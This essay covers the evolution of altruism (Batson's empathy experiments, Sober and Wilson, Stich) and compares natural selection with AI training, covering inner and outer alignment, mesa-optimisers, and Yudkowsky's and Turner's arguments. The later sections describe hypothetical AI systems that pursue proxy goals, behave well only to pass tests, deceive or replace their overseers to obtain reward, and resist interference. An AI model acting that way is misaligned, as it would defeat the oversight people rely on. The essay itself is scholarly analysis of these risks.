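Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) and Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) found that behaviour that maximises a player's own payoff is stable when players can't see each other's preferences and meet at random in a large population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a newcomer who cares about other people gives up 1 unit of payoff so that a partner gains 3. The partner can't recognise this kindness, so has no reason to treat the newcomer differently. The benefit goes to a random member of the population,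 who probably lacks the kind preference, so the preference doesn't spread.

Dekel and colleagues found that the result changes if players can see each other's preferences. Suppose newcomers to a population of refusers help only partners whose preferences visibly match their own. The newcomers get 3 with one another and 1 with everyone else, while the refusers get only 1, so the newcomers increase. In general, when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, so a population in which everyone refuses can't be stable. Real people's preferences are only partly visible. People can often judge each other's characters, but someone who merely looked kind would receive help without returning it.

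Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) kept preferences hidden but let like meet like. They found that a partly moral preference is stable. A player with this preference chooses the action *x* that maximises

(1 − *κ*) π(*x*, *y*) + *κ* π(*x*, *x*)

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the player's own payoff from doing *x* when the partner does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is what the player would get if the partner did *x* too. The weight *κ* (kappa) runs from 0, for someone who considers only their own payoff, to 1, for someone who always does what would be best if both players did it. The second term resembles Kant's test, which asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

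In the game above, a player whose partner helps values helping at 3 and refusing at

4(1 − *κ*) + 1*κ* = 4 − 3*κ*

If the partner helps, helping is at least as good as refusing when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*κ*, which means *κ* must be at least 1/3. If the partner refuses, the player values helping at 3*κ* and refusing at 1, so the threshold is the same.

The stable weight equals the degree to which individuals meet their own type more often than they would by chance, which for relatives is roughly their relatedness. Siblings, at 1/2, would help each other in this game, and first cousins, at 1/8, would not, as Hamilton's rule also predicts. If partners meet at random, the stable weight is zero, which agrees with the earlier results.

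Payoffs depend only on what the players do, so selection need not give people a moral sense exactly as strong as their relatedness to the people around them. Someone who cares about the partner's payoff at least a third as much as their own will also help in this game, because a third of the partner's gain of 3 makes up for their own loss of 1. So will someone who enjoys helping enough to make up for the loss, someone who would feel too guilty if they refused, and an animal that shares food by reflex. They all get the same payoffs, so selection in this game can't favour one over another. Alger and Weibull allow for this, since they claim stability only against preferences that lead to different behaviour.

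Across a wider range of games, some of these motives lead to different choices. Suppose two people have a broken-down car. Pushing takes effort worth 1 to each of them, and the car moves only if both push, in which case each gains 3 overall. Someone who cares about the other's payoff but expects the other to stand still has no reason to push, because they would lose 1 and help nobody. A person with Alger and Weibull's preference and the same expectation values pushing at 4*κ* − 1, and so pushes if *κ* is above 1/4. If people often faced such situations, selection could distinguish between a concern for others and a concern to do what would be best if everyone did it, but not between someone who reasons in this way and someone who simply feels an urge to do their share.

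The result for random meetings doesn't show that players who maximise their own payoff want fitness, even though payoffs in these models are offspring. A creature that hates parting with food would make the same choices in a game about sharing food. The models also usually assume that players know how each action affects their payoffs, but real animals hardly ever know how a choice affects their number of offspring.

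### Reliable parents

Two creatures that behave alike in one game may behave differently when something goes wrong. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson used this idea in *Unto Others* (1998) to argue that selection probably produced psychological altruism. They concentrated on parents. Human children need years of care, and parents who neglect them risk having no grandchildren, so selection should have favoured whatever motives produced that care most reliably.

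Sober and Wilson compared two designs for a parent's motives. In the first, the parent wants her child to be well for the child's own sake, so she helps when she sees that the child needs it. In the second, she wants only pleasure and the absence of pain, and she helps because her child's need distresses her and she believes that helping will end the distress. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that the first design was less likely to arise by mutation or used more energy, so they thought the choice between the two depended on reliability. They argued that the first design was more reliable because it had fewer steps that could fail, and that a parent with both motives would be more reliable still.

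To illustrate the argument, suppose that parents notice a child's need 90% of the time. Suppose also that once they notice, direct concern leads them to help 95% of the time, and distress 90%.

| Parent's motive | Chance that the child gets help |
|---|---|
| Concern for the child | 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
| Relief from distress | 0.9 × 0.90 = 81% |
| Both, if they fail independently | 0.9 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.10) ≈ 89.6% |

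The advantage of direct concern over distress comes entirely from the assumption that it works 95% of the time and distress only 90%. If both work 90% of the time, each parent helps in 81% of cases and selection favours neither. Having both motives is an advantage even without that assumption, but this isn't an argument for altruism in particular. A parent might help to relieve her distress and also, independently, because she fears what the neighbours will say. If each motive works 90% of the time, she will help in 89.1% of cases without caring about the child for its own sake.

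Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, examines the reasons for thinking that the direct route is more reliable. Sober and Wilson observe that distress will not match a parent's beliefs perfectly, since a parent may know that a child is in trouble and feel little. The distress must also be of the right strength, they add, because a child's illness has to matter more to the parent than chocolate ice cream. Stich replies that fear has both problems. Selection could in principle have given people an intrinsic desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Instead, people who see a tiger on the path feel fear, and much more of it than at the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. If selection could tune fear in this way, it could presumably do the same for parental distress.

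Stich adds, crediting the philosopher Edouard Machery, that an altruistic parent wants many other things for their own sakes, so her concern for the child has to be strong enough to outweigh them. The direct design therefore needs tuning as well.

Stich accepts that backup systems, such as a second motive, reduce failures, but notes that they also use resources. People have only one heart and one liver, for example. In the table, adding a second motive to direct concern produces about four more successes per hundred cases. Whether that is worth having depends on the resources needed to build and run the second motive, which Sober and Wilson did not estimate.

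Stich takes a fourth argument much more seriously. A parent who helps only to feel better relies on the belief that helping will make her feel better, and experience could destroy that belief. If her baby has colic and cries for hours whatever she does, she might conclude that looking after the baby brings no relief, and give up. Stich corrects the argument slightly, because the parent might instead conclude that she had tried the wrong remedy and keep looking for the right one. But her care would still depend on a belief that bad luck or a mistaken theory could destroy, whereas a parent who simply wants the baby to be well doesn't need that belief.

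He answers that some mental states work like beliefs but are very hard to change. He calls these states sub-doxastic, meaning below the level of ordinary belief. On Noam Chomsky's theory, speakers follow grammatical rules that they can't state, and holding a false theory of grammar doesn't change how they talk. Similarly, the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke argue that children are born with assumptions about physical objects, and that these assumptions still affect adults who have learned physics that contradicts them. If the link between helping and feeling better is an assumption of this kind, experience can't remove it. The selfish parent will then be as reliable as the loving one, so selection won't favor the loving one.

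This answer works for only the second of the two selfish parents that Stich describes. The first feels bad now and assumes that helping will stop the feeling. However firmly she assumes this, she can also learn that earplugs stop it, and on some nights earplugs will be less trouble. To be as reliable as a loving parent, she would also have to be unable to believe that anything but helping would stop it. The second assumes that she will feel bad later unless she helps, so she has no reason to use earplugs instead.

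The second parent avoids the difficulty, but her motive is now hard to distinguish from love. She will help her child even after friends have convinced her, as fully as they can, that she would feel fine if she didn't. Stich counts her desire to help as instrumental because a desire to avoid pain still helps to produce it. On that view, she would stop helping if she no longer minded feeling bad, but people almost never stop minding that. Her motive might really differ from love and still lead to almost the same behavior, in which case selection could hardly act on the difference.

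Armin Schulz's *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011) defended Sober and Wilson in reply to Stich. Schulz later argued that selection can also favour altruism because it is efficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. It may be more efficient because a parent who wants her child to be well only has to work out what the child needs, whereas a parent who wants relief also has to work out whether meeting that need will bring relief. The altruistic parent's decision would then take slightly less time and effort, though nobody has measured how much less.

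Neither of the two parents Sober and Wilson describe wants descendants. A third parent, who looked after her child only as a means to having grandchildren, would share the selfish parent's weakness, because her care would depend on the belief that the child would one day have children. If a doctor told her that the child was infertile, she would turn her attention to the child's siblings, or to her nieces and nephews. Parents who receive such news usually grieve and go on loving the child. Any correct account of parental love has to explain this, and both of Sober and Wilson's designs can.

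### Batson's experiments

According to John Aubrey, a seventeenth-century writer of short biographies, someone once saw Thomas Hobbes give money to a beggar and asked him why. Hobbes said that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing the beggar. Nobody watching could tell which of the two he wanted to relieve.

The psychologist Daniel Batson found a way to separate the two motives by varying how easily people could leave without helping. A person who wants relief from the distress of seeing a beggar can get it by helping or by leaving, and when leaving is easy, it will often take less effort than helping. A person who wants the beggar to be better off can't achieve that by leaving.

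In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, each participant watched another student, Elaine, on what seemed to be closed-circuit television. Elaine was actually an actress on videotape, and she appeared to suffer as she tried to carry out a task while receiving electric shocks at random moments. After the second trial, she said that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter asked whether the participant would take her place. If they refused, some participants would be free to leave, and others would have to watch eight more trials.

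The researchers also varied how much empathy participants felt, which for Batson means sympathy, compassion and similar feelings for someone in need. Participants had filled in a questionnaire about their values and interests some weeks earlier. They now saw one that Elaine had supposedly completed, with answers either very similar to their own or very different. People tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. The table gives the percentage who agreed to take the shocks.

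| | Free to leave | Must watch eight more trials |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the participant (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the participant (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most people in the low-empathy groups left when escape was easy, as people who wanted relief would do. If those who felt more empathy had also wanted relief, easy escape should have reduced their helping too, but it did not. Each group had only 11 members, so 91% and 82% differ by one person, but 18% and 91% differ by eight.

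Miho Toi and Batson found a similar pattern in 1982. Carol, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident, needed someone to go through lecture notes with her. Some participants expected to see her in class the following week if they refused to help, while others expected not to see her at all. Among participants with low empathy, 76% offered to help if they expected to see her and 33% if they did not. Among those with high empathy, the figures were 81% and 71%.

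Batson and his colleagues ran six experiments that varied how easy it was to escape, including those with Elaine and Carol. One of them, which also used electric shocks, had a different result. When participants were told that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those with high empathy tended to leave if they could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is compatible with altruism, since people can want to help Elaine for her own sake and want even more to avoid severe pain. That is right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a supporter can explain a refusal to help by a stronger desire for something else. The result also suggests that the participants' concern for Elaine was fairly weak.

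An egoist can object that leaving the room may not end the distress. Someone who left their mother in trouble would expect to keep thinking about her, and would know that only helping could bring relief. The participants who felt most for Elaine may have expected the same. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying whether participants thought they could easily put the person in need out of their minds. Those with more empathy still helped more when they expected to forget easily, which counts against the objection, at least for strangers.

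Fear of other people's disapproval could also explain why people help. To test this, Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) had participants read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who hoped to make a friend, and gave them a chance to spend time with her. In one condition, the notes and the reply went in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn of the request. In the other, both she and the experimenter would know if the participant refused. Participants with more empathy offered more time in both conditions, so fear of disapproval did not explain the difference.

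Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) proposed that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so that helping the other is a way of helping oneself. They asked people to choose the pair of overlapping circles that best showed their relationship with the person in need, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" to describe that relationship. The help would be selfish only if people believed that they and the other were literally the same person, as a woman saving for her old age believes that she and the old woman she will become are the same person. The answers may show that people feel close to the person in need, but they don't show that people believe this.

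Most of these studies were small, and many small studies in psychology have failed to replicate. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues tested the link between empathy and helping on 680 people online, with an analysis plan registered in advance, and found clear support for it. They also found a problem with a common method, used in the experiments with Janet and Carol, which asks one group to imagine how the person feels and another to stay objective. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first instruction may do little or nothing, while the second lowers empathy. The "high-empathy" participants may therefore have been reacting normally, while the others were trying not to. The comparison still shows what happens when empathy falls, though an instruction to be objective might also discourage helping in other ways.

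### Remaining explanations

Batson concluded that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for the results. But many people believe that God knows what they do, even when sealed envelopes hide it from other people, and that he punishes those who fail to help. If they also think he is stricter when they feel sorry for someone, a desire to avoid punishment would produce the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Batson's group never tested this explanation. A first test could compare believers with people who have never believed in such a God.

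Very young children seem unlikely to worry about divine punishment or their reputations. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds would cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. Children of 20 months became less willing to help after being rewarded for it, which would be strange if they had been helping for rewards. But their parents may have praised them for helping long before the experiment, and no study of toddlers has excluded as many selfish explanations as Batson's work with adults has.

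Help that has no selfish motive may still not come from concern for the other person. Some of it may be a habit that persists because it was rewarded in the past, or an inherited response with no goal. People may also want to follow their community's rules as an end in itself. A participant who helps Elaine because "one should help people in trouble" may care more about the rule than about her.

Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, uses this last possibility to question the whole search for an evolutionary explanation. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Batson's participants were psychological altruists. But all were Americans and nearly all were college students, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies often differ psychologically from the rest of humanity. Altruism might be common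 in these societies and rare elsewhere, like skill at throwing an American football.

Stich gives two examples of how a culture could produce intrinsic desires. Tom ran every day as a teenager because he wanted to make the Olympic team. He later realised that he would never be fast enough, and now he runs because he wants to run. Emma obeyed her community's rules because she feared that God would punish her. She no longer believes this, but she still wants to obey some of the rules. In both cases, an instrumental desire became intrinsic after the original reason for it was gone. Stich also describes Chandra Sripada's theory that selection gave people a mechanism for acquiring intrinsic desires to follow local rules, because following the same rules as one's neighbours is advantageous. In a community whose rules require helping, people would then come to want to help.

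If this is right, selection explains why people can acquire such desires, and local history explains why they acquired these. Stich allows that other altruistic desires, such as a parent's desire for a child's welfare, may be innate. His doubt is much less plausible about the parental desire, since parents have to look after children in every society.

It is hard to say whether desires that come from local rules are altruistic. According to Stich's 2016 paper, people who act on an intrinsic desire to help, acquired from local rules, are psychological altruists. According to the encyclopedia entry he co-wrote, most intrinsic desires to comply with rules are neither egoistic nor altruistic. The answer depends on what the person ends up wanting. If Emma visits a sick neighbour because the rules require it, she will stop when the community drops the rule, unless she has come to want the neighbour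 to be well.

None of Batson's experiments tried to separate these two motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and his colleagues have made a strong case against many selfish explanations but have not yet established that people are altruists. Stich suggests adapting the experiments and repeating them in societies with different rules about whom to help. If people help strangers they feel empathy for even where no rule requires it, local rules can't fully explain why they help.

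## How the comparison with AI training works

Natural selection acts on motives only through the behaviour they cause, so it can't favour a loving parent over a selfish one who helps just as reliably. AI training has a similar limitation. It scores what a system does and adjusts the system to score better, but it doesn't set the system's goals directly.

### How training adjusts a network

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each word that might come next. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

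Training improves the model's guesses by reducing its loss, a number that is higher when the output is worse. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.2, its loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.25, the loss would be about 1.39. In a procedure called gradient descent, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After billions of repetitions, the model predicts text well, though nobody has decided what any particular weight should do.

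In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, and training makes actions that earned reward more likely. Suppose a cleaning robot sees a can on the floor and puts it in the bin with probability *p*. To keep the example small, let a single weight θ fix this probability, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶿ). If the robot bins the can and receives a reward *R*, the simplest method adds to θ the amount

α × *R* × (1 − *p*)

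where α sets the size of the step. If *p* is 0.3, α is 0.5 and *R* is 1, θ rises by 0.35 and the robot's chance of binning the next can rises from 30% to about 38%. If *R* is 0, nothing changes. The reward is a number in the training program that decides how far the weight moves, and the robot need not be able to detect it.

Chatbot developers generally use both methods. They first train a model to predict text, then reinforce the answers that people or automated checks rate highly.

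### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms inner and outer alignment. The paper begins with a version of the distinction between function and motive. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer looked for a shape that would, but the cap has no goal. Hubinger and colleagues call something an optimiser only if it searches through options, such as possible plans, for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. Deep Blue was an optimiser in this sense, but most image-classifying networks probably aren't.

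A network might become an optimiser during training if planning helps it to score well. There would then be two optimisers, the training program and the network, and each would have its own objective. Write *B* for the training objective and *M* for the objective that the network uses to choose its behaviour π. If the network always finds the best behaviour by its own standard, training looks for

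best θ = arg max *B*(π(θ)), where π(θ) = arg max *M*(π, θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, "arg max" means the choice that gives the highest value, and both objectives are averages over the situations that come up. *B* depends only on behaviour, so two networks with different objectives get the same score if they behave alike in training.

In these terms, outer alignment is the match between *B* and what the designers want, and inner alignment is the match between *M* and *B*. Many writers now use "inner alignment" more loosely, applying it to any goal that a trained system pursues, whether or not the system searches through plans.

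Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner alignment failure with a system that learns to find its way through mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so a system that seeks red things will score as well as one that seeks doors. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the system that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

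The designers could prevent this by including blue doors in training, but some goals are harder to separate. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward is evidence that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But a system that wants to press the button and a system that wants the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot favour either.

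Other systems behave well only while they lack some option or piece of knowledge. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors will keep a house clean until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist, and cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. This robot would stop cleaning if it lost that belief, just as a parent who helps her child only because she expects relief would stop helping if she no longer expected it.

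They expect training to favour proxies for much the same reason that selection gave foragers a taste for sugar. A network with a suitable proxy needn't work out how each action affects the training objective. Designers who train a network to compute quickly might therefore make proxies more likely. Training also proceeds in small steps, so the network may become good at pursuing proxies before it can represent how they relate to the objective.

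Evolution plays a modest part in their paper. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rely on evolution much more heavily. They use it to argue that AI systems more capable than people will probably have goals that nobody intended. The argument, as it appears across their writings, runs as follows:

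1. Natural selection built human brains by favouring one thing, inclusive fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue inclusive fitness. They pursue things that went with it in ancestral conditions.
3. This made little difference until human intelligence produced technology, such as contraception, that broke the old connections.
4. Training resembles natural selection in the respect that led to this result. A process outside the system adjusts it according to how its behaviour scores, and has no direct way to give it a goal.
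5. So training on an objective, however exact, need not produce a system that pursues that objective, and the difference may become obvious only when the system is very capable.

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) defends the claim about human motives without mentioning AI. Yudkowsky writes that a toaster doesn't contain its designer's intelligence and won't reshape itself if somebody tries to cram in a whole loaf. The toaster's purpose was in the designer's mind, and taste buds likewise contain nothing about reproduction.

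MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky, applies this to AI. It stresses that fitness was a very simple and exact objective, so the trouble was not that selection favoured the wrong thing. It also stresses that the trouble came late. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, modern humans had been building up knowledge for some 40,000 years when they took up farming, and their behaviour still served fitness then. Technology later advanced very fast by the standards of natural selection, and many of the old connections between behaviour and fitness failed at about the same time. A developer who watched an AI system behave well through most of its development could be in a similar position. Soares likewise says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what humans pursued and what served them became a big one after a "technological upgrade".

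Their 2025 book adds that the results are hard to predict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares ask who could have foreseen, from natural selection alone, that a creature built to seek energy would invent sucralose, a sweetener that provides none. Developers can reward an AI system when people approve of its answers. If the system later gains more power than it had in training, it might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

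The weakest part of this argument is the step from one case to a general expectation. Yudkowsky replies that evolution is the only known case in which an outer process of this kind produced general intelligence, and that people who point to differences between gradient descent and natural selection tend to overlook this. (The book does discuss those differences, which *Resources for Chapter 4*, a page on its website, lists among the questions the chapter covers.) But a single case can't show how often something happens, so much of the argument depends on whether there is a reason to expect the same result again.

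Yudkowsky argues, without relying on evolution, that training corrects false beliefs much more reliably than unwanted goals. In the maze with red doors, a system that believes the door is on the left when it is on the right will miss the reward, and training will change that belief. A system that wants red things still gets the reward, so training doesn't change that goal. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "hits back" against wrong predictions but not against goals that happen to score well. He adds that good reasoning has a fairly simple core that works almost everywhere, whereas nothing comparably simple would lead a system to want what its designers want. He therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

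How far this applies depends on which situations designers can include in training. If one maze in a hundred had a blue door and a red object somewhere else, a system that seeks red things would earn 99% of the available reward and a system that seeks doors would earn all of it, so training could favor the second. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for situations that designers can't safely include, especially a real opportunity to take control from them. Giving that opportunity during training to a system that would take it would cause the disaster that training is supposed to prevent.

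### Two ways to match people with machines

The argument treats evolution as the trainer and the human being as the trained system. But people also learn during their lives, and the brain has something like a reward. Eating sweet food or having sex activates circuits that make a person more likely to repeat whatever led to the experience. This suggests a different comparison, in which training corresponds to learning within a lifetime.

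| | Evolution as the training | A lifetime of learning as the training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, over many generations | Connections in one person's brain |
| Objective | Inclusive fitness | The output of the brain's reward system |
| Trained system | The human being | The adult, with the desires they have acquired |
| Contraception | An inner failure: people don't pursue the objective | Closer to an outer failure: the reward system rewards sex, with or without conception |

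If we treat evolution as the training process, the couple who use contraception are a clear case of inner misalignment. A more exact objective wouldn't have helped, because selection already favoured fitness itself.

If training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, the same couple learned to want sex because it was rewarding. It is still rewarding with a condom, so they are doing what their reward system reinforces. If anything went wrong, it was in the reward, which responds to sex and not to conception. An engineer would call this an outer failure, meaning that the reward was badly chosen. The term fits loosely, since it implies a designer whose wishes the reward fails to capture, and selection had no wishes. But the comparison suggests a different remedy, choosing a better reward. That may be difficult too. A brain can't easily reward conception because nobody feels it happen. Similarly,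 engineers reward approval because they can measure it and can't measure whether an answer really helped.

*Two notions of a goal* supports comparing AI training with lifetime learning, on the grounds that humans are born with very few goals (wanting to suckle is one) and learn the rest from feedback. This is compatible with evidence that infants prefer some tastes to others, because an inborn liking for sweetness can count as part of the reward system through which an infant learns to want a particular biscuit.

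Selection and learning both shaped people, and both kinds of process appear in the simulations by Singh, Lewis and Barto, where the best reward for a learner usually differed from fitness. In the table's terms, that difference is part of an inner failure if the whole process counts as the training, and an outer failure if only the creature's learning does. So people can agree on all the facts about contraception and still disagree about which kind of failure it is.

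### Reward that shapes a system without becoming its goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people mostly don't want reward itself, though the comparison with lifetime learning may suggest that they do. Turner also argues that AI systems that learn by reinforcement needn't want it either. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward.

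Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward comes while the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever computations led it from one to the other. Later the robot becomes clever enough to learn that the button produces reward. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never reinforced decisions made to get the button pressed. The robot might even avoid the button if it wants the rubbish put away and can foresee that pressing the button would make it want only to press buttons, since it would then stop putting rubbish away. Similarly, Turner thinks most people avoid becoming addicts because addiction would push out other things they care about.

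Turner uses evolution to answer the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward and so should produce systems that want it. Evolution selected for fitness but did not produce creatures that want fitness. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always comes with reward. If a system gets reward only at the goal of a maze, and the goal is the only red object there, training favours seeking the goal and seeking red things exactly as much as seeking reward.

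Some learning methods have been mathematically proven to eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume, roughly, that the learner tries everything. If the most rewarding thing available were cocaine on the other side of the world, a person who learned this way would eventually have to go there and try it. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Real learners don't explore like that, so Turner thinks we can learn little about them from the proofs.

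Turner limits his argument to policy gradient methods, and the cleaning robot's rule is a very simple example of these. He accepts that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and expects capable AI systems to care about it to some lesser degree. He also says that he hadn't analysed systems that begin as language models. This matters because a language model has read about rewards and scores before its reinforcement learning starts. It may already be able to reason about what will score well, and training can then reinforce that reasoning. Turner gives good grounds for thinking that reward need not become a system's goal, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in a particular system.

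Turner and Yudkowsky thus use the same premise about evolution for opposite purposes. Turner uses it to set aside one fear, that a clever system will seize control of its own reward. MIRI's essay separately describes how a system that did want a high reward could get it by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. Yudkowsky therefore expects disaster whether a system wants the reward or something nobody chose.

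*The Standard Analogy*, Davis's fictional dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir, presents this as the main disagreement. A system that values presses of the reward button is an outer failure, and one that values something that merely accompanied reward is an inner failure. Simplicia grants that both can happen but denies that they are the only possible outcomes. She thinks designers who study how training works can predict what a set-up will produce and choose one that produces what they want. Doomimir thinks present methods are not nearly precise enough for that.

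### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument from evolution establishes the weak conclusion that selection for an objective need not produce a desire for it. One clear case is enough to show this, and humans are one. Training an AI system to be helpful therefore doesn't guarantee that it wants to be helpful. It may still want to be, since some training may produce the intended goal.

The strong conclusion is that a capable AI system will by default pursue something disastrously different from what its designers wanted. It needs several further premises:

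- The system will have goals, and will plan to achieve them in situations unlike its training.
- Its goals will usually differ from the intended ones, and not just occasionally.
- The difference will persist as the system becomes more capable. Yudkowsky relies here on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.
- Almost any such goal will give the system a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering. This is known as instrumental convergence.
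- People won't discover and correct the problem while they still can.

Evolution gives some support to the premise that the system will have goals, because it is an outer process that produced creatures that plan. But it also produced plants, which don't plan. Hubinger and colleagues say that we understand very little about when training produces optimisers.

Yudkowsky argues that training will usually produce the wrong goals, because a huge number of goals would fit any set of training cases and few of them are what the designers want. We can't conclude much from the number of goals, though, because training isn't equally likely to produce each one. The berries our ancestors ate were sweet and also cast shadows, but people evolved a liking only for the sweetness, which was easy to detect and useful to pursue. If training also favours goals that are easy to represent, it matters whether the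 intended goal is one of them. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that it often isn't, and that several proxies will usually be simpler than the training objective.

The human case provides almost no evidence about whether such a mismatch would be disastrous. Contraception defeated the function of sexual desire, but that alone harmed nobody, because natural selection has no interests. To show that a mismatch would harm people, Yudkowsky and Soares use a different comparison, which AI Frontiers also reports. Most people wish orangutans well and still destroy their forests, because they want the land. That example is about what happens when one group is much more powerful than another and wants the same resources. It would be just as relevant if the more powerful group had acquired its goals without selection.

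Nobody supervised human evolution, so nobody could notice a worrying desire in a hominid and change the training. AI developers can test a system, retrain it or decline to release it. Yudkowsky replies that tests on weaker systems may not reveal how stronger ones will behave, that a system that understands the tests may behave well in order to pass them, and that the first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again. He writes that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he claims that they won't solve the problem in time with present methods. Most of the support for that claim comes from these arguments about testing and second chances, which depend little on the history of human desire.

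## Objections to the comparison and the replies

Most critics of the comparison with evolution accept the weak conclusion that selection for an objective need not produce a desire for it. They object to using what happened to humans to predict what will happen to AI systems. A more far-reaching objection is that nothing went wrong in the human case.

### Are humans a success?

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 essay by Jacob Cannell, argues that the size of the human population proves human evolution was an alignment success. There are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell estimates that if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. Soares had pointed out that people invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction. Cannell replies that this criticises one detail of a design that worked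 extremely well overall.

Whether it worked depends on what selection favours. A reader of the essay objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the species shrinks. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but also harms everyone in the population, and the harm grows with the proportion *p* who carry it. Without the gene, each individual leaves one offspring on average. With it, the averages are

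non-carriers: 1 − 0.2*p*
carriers: 1.05 × (1 − 0.2*p*)

Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to everyone. Once it has, each individual leaves only 0.84 offspring, and the population shrinks by 16% each generation. A gene with the opposite effects, which harmed its carriers slightly and helped everybody, would die out even though it would have made the species more numerous.

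Cannell answers that selection also acts on whole populations, and that a gene carried by all ten survivors of a population of a million is hardly a success. Selection between populations is usually much weaker than selection within them, because individuals are born and die far more often than populations do. Selection on human genes therefore did not mainly favour large populations. People also pass up easy ways to make their own genes more common, such as donating to sperm banks. Soares replies to arguments of this kind that people trade fitness away for other things they want.

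Cannell adds that some people, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines, have consciously pursued something like fitness. But a noble who wanted as many descendants as possible would have valued his illegitimate children as much as his heir. Many nobles left nearly everything to one son, which suggests they wanted the family's name and estate to survive.

The size of the human population doesn't affect the weak conclusion, because a species can be numerous without its members wanting descendants. Cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, and nobody concludes from this that cattle want descendants.

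Human population growth bears more on the strong conclusion that a capable AI system will by default pursue something disastrous. Humans became very powerful while wanting only proxies for fitness, and so far there are more of us as a result. Cannell argues that if this usually ended badly, we would find the ruins of other species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing. But it seems more likely that we find no such ruins because hardly any species ever became that intelligent. Cannell also acknowledges that a species that had died out this way would not be around to look back on its history.

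A total for the whole species also hides how little most individuals care about fitness. Suppose a single AI system took control of the world and cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. The success of *Homo sapiens* would give us little reason to expect that system to treat us well.

### A target that moves

MIRI's version of the argument stresses that fitness was a simple and exact objective. But it is doubtful that fitness was an objective in the sense that a training objective is. When soot blackened the trees around English industrial cities, dark peppered moths became harder for birds to see and largely replaced the pale ones. The pale moths returned when the air got cleaner.

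Suppose each moth has 300 offspring, and in a sooty wood 1% of pale moths' offspring survive to breed and 1.33% of dark moths' do. Pale moths then have a fitness of 3 and dark moths a fitness of 4. If the two start in equal numbers, dark moths make up 88% of the population after seven generations, because (4/3)⁷ is about 7.5. The fitness values measure how strongly the birds favour dark moths, but the trait the birds favour is colour, dark in a sooty wood and pale in a clean one. A breeder who liked pale moths and bred only from those could calculate their fitness in the same way, but nobody would say she was breeding for fitness.

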